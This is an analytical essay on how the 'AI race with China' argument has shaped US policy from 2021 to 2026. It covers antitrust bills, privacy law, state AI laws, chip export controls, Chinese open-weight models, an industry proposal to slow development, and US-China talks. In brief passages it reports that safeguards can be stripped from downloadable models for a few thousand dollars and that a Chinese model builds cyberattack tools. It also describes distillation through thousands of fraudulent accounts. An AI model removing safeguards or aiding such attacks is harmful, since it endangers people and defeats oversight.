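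But the argument that "proved deadly," according to the Los Angeles Times, was about hate speech. In the spring of 2022, a group of law professors, some of whom had received funding from Google, argued that the bill could stop platforms from removing hate speech and misinformation. Four Democratic senators then asked for changes. Klobuchar could not agree without losing Republicans, many of whom wanted platforms to remove less content. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, declined to hold a vote and said the bill lacked the support to pass, though its sponsors insisted they had the votes.

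After Congress adjourned, a spokeswoman for CCIA's campaign, Don't Break What Works (2022), attributed the outcome to bipartisan concerns about national security, privacy, content moderation and inflation, listing national security first. The campaign had an interest in saying that its arguments worked. Still, if the bill was only a few votes short, which is consistent with Schumer's account, even a secondary argument could have mattered. The China argument probably made it easier for senators such as Coons to oppose the bill, but nothing in the interviews suggests that it would have been enough alone.

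### Privacy and Chinese law

The AI Now Institute found the same reasoning in debates about personal data. Its oldest example was Zuckerberg's warning to Congress in 2018 that requiring consent for facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. Its most recent was from September 2022, when a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, said that a proposed federal privacy law could make American companies less competitive when the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". That February, the Chamber's *U.S. Antitrust Legislative Proposals* (2022) had made a similar case against the antitrust bills. It described a race with "China and Europe", even though Europe was regulating the same companies most heavily.

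Arguments like these assume that Chinese companies can use personal data as they please. The institute replied that China had a growing body of law on data protection and data security, and that the United States was unusual in having no general federal privacy law. It added that the experts it relied on did not consider the Chinese rules sufficient or assume that the authorities enforced them.

This is a good answer to the Chamber, whose argument was about companies. It is less convincing as an answer to worries about the Chinese state, since a government can restrict what Alibaba does with people's data while still collecting the data itself. It also leaves open whether consent rules slow AI down, since privacy laws could do so in both countries. Congress did not pass the federal bill, but the institute offered no evidence that the Chamber's remark about China was the reason.

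Some people also claim that Chinese firms have an advantage, whatever the law says, because Chinese society cares less about privacy. As an example, the institute quoted Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, who said that people in China are often more willing to give up "some degree of privacy for security or convenience". In reply, it pointed to protests of the kind that Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak had described in 2021. Those protests show that some people in China do care about privacy, but testing Lee's comparison with other countries would take surveys. The rest of Lee's remark, which the essay gives in a footnote, supports the institute, because he said that China punishes people who sell private data, probably more severely than the United States or Europe does.

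Kerry McInerney, one of the contributors whom Kak and West credited, has argued that the arms race narrative also draws on anti-Chinese racial rhetoric, and that earlier critics paid too little attention to it. The profit motive explains why an executive would repeat that Chinese people don't care about privacy, but not why an American audience would believe it without asking for figures. If older stereotypes partly explain that belief, the race claim could keep its appeal even where no company gains from it, and exposing the lobbyists would not be enough to dispel it.

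### Competition policy in Washington and Beijing

The AI Now Institute acknowledged that the race claim had not always prevailed. In July 2021 President Biden signed an executive order on competition which said that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization" but competition and innovation by firms small and large. The institute called this "a clear refutation" of the industry's logic. The order rejected that logic but did not show that it was false. It is still strong evidence about the argument's influence, because it shows that the White House had heard the argument and turned it down two months before CCIA and the former officials presented it to the House.

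China's own antitrust enforcement did more to weaken the companies' case. By 2021, two years after Sandberg said that nobody would break up Chinese companies, China was taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, two of its largest technology companies. The week that the twelve officials wrote to Congress, the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators wanted to break up Alipay, the payments app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Axios observed that the officials' letter did not mention any of this.

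China's restraint of its tech companies does not prove that such restraint is harmless. The institute also relayed a less flattering interpretation from some scholars, who think Beijing was using the threat of antitrust enforcement to reassert control over private industry and bring companies into line with its industrial policy. Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission hinted at something similar when she said that the power of an unchecked monopoly "can rival that of the state". If these scholars are right, a defender of Big Tech could reply that China was making its leading companies serve the state's goals while American reformers proposed to weaken theirs. That reply would mean abandoning Sandberg's claim that Chinese giants grow without interference.

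The crackdown also ended. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper dates it from 2020 to late 2022, after which the government loosened its restrictions to help the economy grow. An opponent of antitrust could take that as a sign that the restrictions had hurt the economy. The loosening had already begun when the institute published its essay in April 2023, but the institute wrote as if the crackdown were still the direction of policy.

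### The timeline as evidence

The AI Now Institute used its timeline to show that the race claim had grown from "a sporadic talking point" into "an increasingly institutionalized position". Its best example is the NSCAI's succession by Schmidt's private SCSP, which went on to recommend "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI. But the claim had an institution behind it almost from the start, because Congress created the NSCAI in 2018, only a year after the timeline begins and before Sandberg or Whittaker had spoken on the subject.

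The timeline dates the NSCAI's final report to May 2021, two months too late, and the essay dates it to 2022, although the essay's footnote gives the right year. These errors do not affect the argument, since the report still comes before the House bills on the timeline's date, but they are a reason to check other entries before relying on the order of events.

Selection is a bigger problem. The essay does not explain how the entries were chosen, and a list of people invoking the race will give the impression that everyone was invoking it. Interest in AI rose steeply in those years, so mentions of China in connection with AI would have become more common even if lobbyists had used the argument no more often than before. To show that the argument was becoming more prominent, one would want to know how often lobbyists raised China compared with, say, consumer prices or privacy, and whether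 the proportion changed.

Even a complete set of quotations would show only that people used the argument. Judging its effect requires looking at what legislators did after hearing it. The essay does not mention that the antitrust bills had failed four months before it was published, or that a Senate amendment brought in TikTok. That amendment is the clearest sign in the episode that talk of China changed what Congress was prepared to pass.

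## State AI laws, chip export controls and talks with Beijing, 2025 to 2026

The antitrust bills of 2021 would have applied to large platforms whether or not they built AI. When states began writing laws about AI itself, opponents used the race claim against those too. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reported that a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Industry advocates had also made ordinary economic arguments against the bill, according to Responsible Statecraft, so the veto does not show that the China argument mattered most.

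### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, a sweeping form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Announcing a hearing that month, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, collected similar arguments for the moratorium. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist complained that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down".

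The lobbyist had a point, because fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one, but that is a reason for Congress to write a single national standard. The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. The argument for a single standard supports ten years without rules only if one assumes that any rule at all helps China. Whittaker had attributed that assumption to the industry in 2019, and the moratorium is the clearest example of it.

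In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A month later, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* warned that conflating AI leadership with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". The Senate had just resisted that argument, so the moratorium is a poor example of its power, but the count exaggerates the opposition because Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost. That September he was still arguing that the country should put beating China ahead of regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Congress then left the moratorium out of its 2026 defence bill while President Trump prepared an executive order, according to a report cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

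The White House was more receptive. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required companies to report on safety. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said it showed that Trump had been right. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, before anyone had seen R1, though a general worry about China may have contributed to the promise. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 began by declaring a race for "global dominance" and called for fewer regulatory barriers.

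### What the lobbying record shows

The journalist Yi-Ling Liu's May 2026 article in Transformer draws on a forthcoming paper by Liu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. The four trace how technology companies have used the race claim to ask for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

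The claim also has financial backing. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund to support AI-friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The fund raised more than $100 million.

Like AI Now's timeline, this history is better evidence of who made the claim than of whether it persuaded policymakers. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm, has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China. Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists use the argument "because it works". But Andreessen was describing his own persuasiveness, and lobbyists can be wrong about what persuades people. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, provides better evidence. It found that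 industry witnesses linked unfettered AI development to American values and that a number of senators then made the same link. But the senators may have agreed before the witnesses spoke.

Transformer's account also suggests that the race claim did not come only from Big Tech. Some of the people who shaped Biden's policy worried mainly about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that shared this concern, funded two of the think tanks involved and a programme that placed AI fellows in government. The foundation had close links with Anthropic, so this group had commercial ties, but it does not seem to have aimed to shield Google or Amazon from antitrust. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

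### Lower standards for military AI

AI Now has extended the critique to military safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by the institute's Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, examines risk thresholds, the limits on how much danger a society will accept from a technology. Engineers developed such limits for nuclear systems during the Cold War and still judge defence equipment by them, but governments have not agreed on any for AI. Khlaaf and West argued that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have set looser standards of their own, citing an arms race and speculative threats to human existence to justify them. They called this "safety revisionism" and concluded that it lets armed forces adopt AI models that have not met the standards for other critical systems, which weakens the national security that the race is supposed to protect.

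This is a stronger argument than showing who profits, because it should worry someone who cares only about American military strength. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has supplied evidence for part of it. In an order to integrate AI into a variety of military systems, which Arbel and Tokson quote, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what an AI system does and what people want. Hegseth was openly accepting a lower threshold for speed. He could be right in some cases, since armies at war do use equipment they would reject in peacetime. Khlaaf and West's conclusion holds only if failures of these systems would do more harm than delay, which will vary from a logistics program to a targeting system.

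Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations gave a civilian example of the problem on 11 September 2026, on a Washington panel with AI Now's Amba Kak. The moderator had asked the speakers to set China aside for a moment, according to the transcript in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026). Duffy said that officials rushing to support AI had shortcut the permitting process for a data centre in Memphis, with terrible results for the people living nearby. The harm came from haste, since the law already provided protections.

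### Chip sales to China

Export controls are the hardest case for Whittaker's account, because supporters justify them with the race claim even though they stop American companies from selling products. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Nvidia, which designs most of them, called such controls "misguided", and a trade council that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed strengthening them. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that selling these chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country".

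Almost any policy benefits some company. A ban on chip sales can be made to fit the account because Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese laboratories that want them. But if banning sales and permitting them both count as proof that the race claim serves the industry, nothing could count against the account. A fairer test is whether the claim prevails when it would cost powerful companies money.

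The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China. Under Trump, the government moved towards allowing them, while the talk of a race continued. Sacks said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and by this definition selling chips to China could be a way to win. By September 2025 the administration had advanced plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell there in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In May 2026 it cleared ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, according to a Reuters report listed in *The Closing Window* (2026). The government had adopted a version of the race claim that suited the chipmakers, so they did not have to defeat it. This supports Whittaker's critique more strongly than the original controls contradict it.

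Congress has been less accommodating. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised places. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, argued at a hearing for a policy that Nvidia opposes, saying that the United States must keep "a decisive lead in the AI race", as quoted in AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*.

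### Chinese models in American companies

Moolenaar used the claim again on 20 November 2026, when he and Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the House Select Committee on China's report *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The two committees had spent seven months investigating why American businesses use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, were using them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairmen want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build an American alternative.

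Here the race claim supports regulation, and American businesses would bear the cost. The chairmen's proposal would nonetheless help American AI laboratories by removing some of their cheapest competition. The committees had consulted those laboratories, and one laboratory supplied some of the most alarming evidence in the report. Companies still benefit from the claim, although Amazon and Google are not the obvious winners they were in Whittaker's essays.

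American export controls, adopted to win the race, may also have strengthened the products that the chairmen now want to restrict. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the controls made models that users can run and adapt themselves more valuable in China.

In an edited interview in the AI Now Institute's *Open Source* in February 2026, Whittaker said that open models can be useful but do nothing to address the concentration of data and computing power, which has long worried her. She and the chairmen start from very different positions but agree that people who use a free, downloadable model can still become dependent. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access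 to its most advanced models.

She also described the United States and China as "two poles of power in AI". She said American dominance grew out of the commercialisation of the internet, while China limited American firms' reach and built its own platforms. She thought other countries were right to be anxious about their position. She gave China much more weight than in 2021, when she and Suchman called its dominance a "mythical specter", but the two descriptions need not contradict each other, since a country can be powerful without being dominant. She was still no enthusiast for the technology, and said half the industry was "praying to a sky god that lives on an Nvidia chip". The interview does not address who gains from the race claim, which her 2021 essays discuss in far more detail.

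### The companies that asked to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing their progress for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Trump rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

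Seven years after Whittaker complained that the industry's talk of China made any pause look like losing, the heads of leading AI companies wanted to slow down and the president refused to help them. This does not fit well with her account, in which industry makes the argument and politicians accept it.

A defender of that account could reply that a joint slowdown would also suit the companies, since the leaders would stay ahead with less effort. Four subscribers to AI services made a related argument when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They said that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than competition would require give customers less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that they did not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also accepted that companies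 may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver" for conversations about safety, though Altman said that the work need not wait for one.

The case creates a problem for critics who want both more competition and more caution. In July, senior staff at several laboratories had signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If that pressure comes from other American companies, breaking up the largest ones could increase it. Legislation binding every company would avoid this problem, and the plaintiffs' argument does not rule it out.

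But it would not bind DeepSeek. This raises the worry in the title of Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a discussion published nine days after Amodei's essay. On CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the belief that China would keep racing and win if America slowed down "complete BS". Whether he is right depends partly on China's goals.

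### Whether there is a race

Chinese plans offer little evidence that Beijing is rushing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive AI strategy does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies are mostly running "several different AI races", such as making models more efficient.

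The spending gap is also large. Reports that Chan cited in his testimony put Big Tech's planned AI investment for 2026 at about $650 billion, while Alibaba was raising its spending above its three-year, $50 billion plan. Most of this money goes into data centres and chips, so the spending gap is a rough guide to the gap in computing power. It is also a reason Chinese companies might prefer to compete on efficiency.

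The gap between the models is much smaller. The House chairmen wrote that one can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example was an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the Zhipu model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That lag is still close to six months, and the more important change is that anyone can now download such a model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

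Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having but deny that it amounts to winning a race. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, but they can find no equivalent in AI to the Moon landing that ended it. They also argue that a leader helps its pursuers. When OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked. DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. Chinese companies also practice distillation, which means training models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic has described distillation campaigns involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The House chairmen use similar evidence to argue that China is reaching parity through theft, but it equally suggests that faster American progress speeds up China's.

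Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades. One of their examples, the lithography used to make the most advanced chips, weakens their case because AI depends on those chips. They doubt that self-improving AI could turn a short lead into a lasting one, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and China is adding electricity generation much faster. But AI already does so much of the leading companies' programming that the possibility deserves more weight than they give it. If they are right, the United States could slow down somewhat without losing anything permanent, but otherwise a lead of five months could matter a great deal.

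*The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compared how officials and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. American officials treated DeepSeek's Nvidia chips as evidence that export controls were leaking and that more were needed. Chinese state media treated the same chips as evidence that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself. Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race. They conclude that the race is "not a fact that the commentary describes".

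That goes too far, because a race that people bring about by believing in it is still a race. But the cycle implies that governments have some control over how intense the race becomes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold.

### The talks with Beijing

The two governments have begun to discuss limits. After a summit in Beijing earlier in 2026, both sides signalled interest in AI "guardrails", according to The Wire China. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Washington in September, and the United States then announced a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) covers both. After a further meeting in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed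 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

These talks weaken the premise that China will never accept restraint, which opponents of regulation had treated as too obvious to need evidence. Whether that premise holds now depends on what Beijing agrees to and whether anyone can verify it. The race could still continue, because a dialogue does not oblige either country to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for decades while building more of them.

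The talks with Beijing also make it harder to portray restraint as disloyal. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation while sitting beside two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. By the end of the year, Trump was discussing guardrails with Xi.
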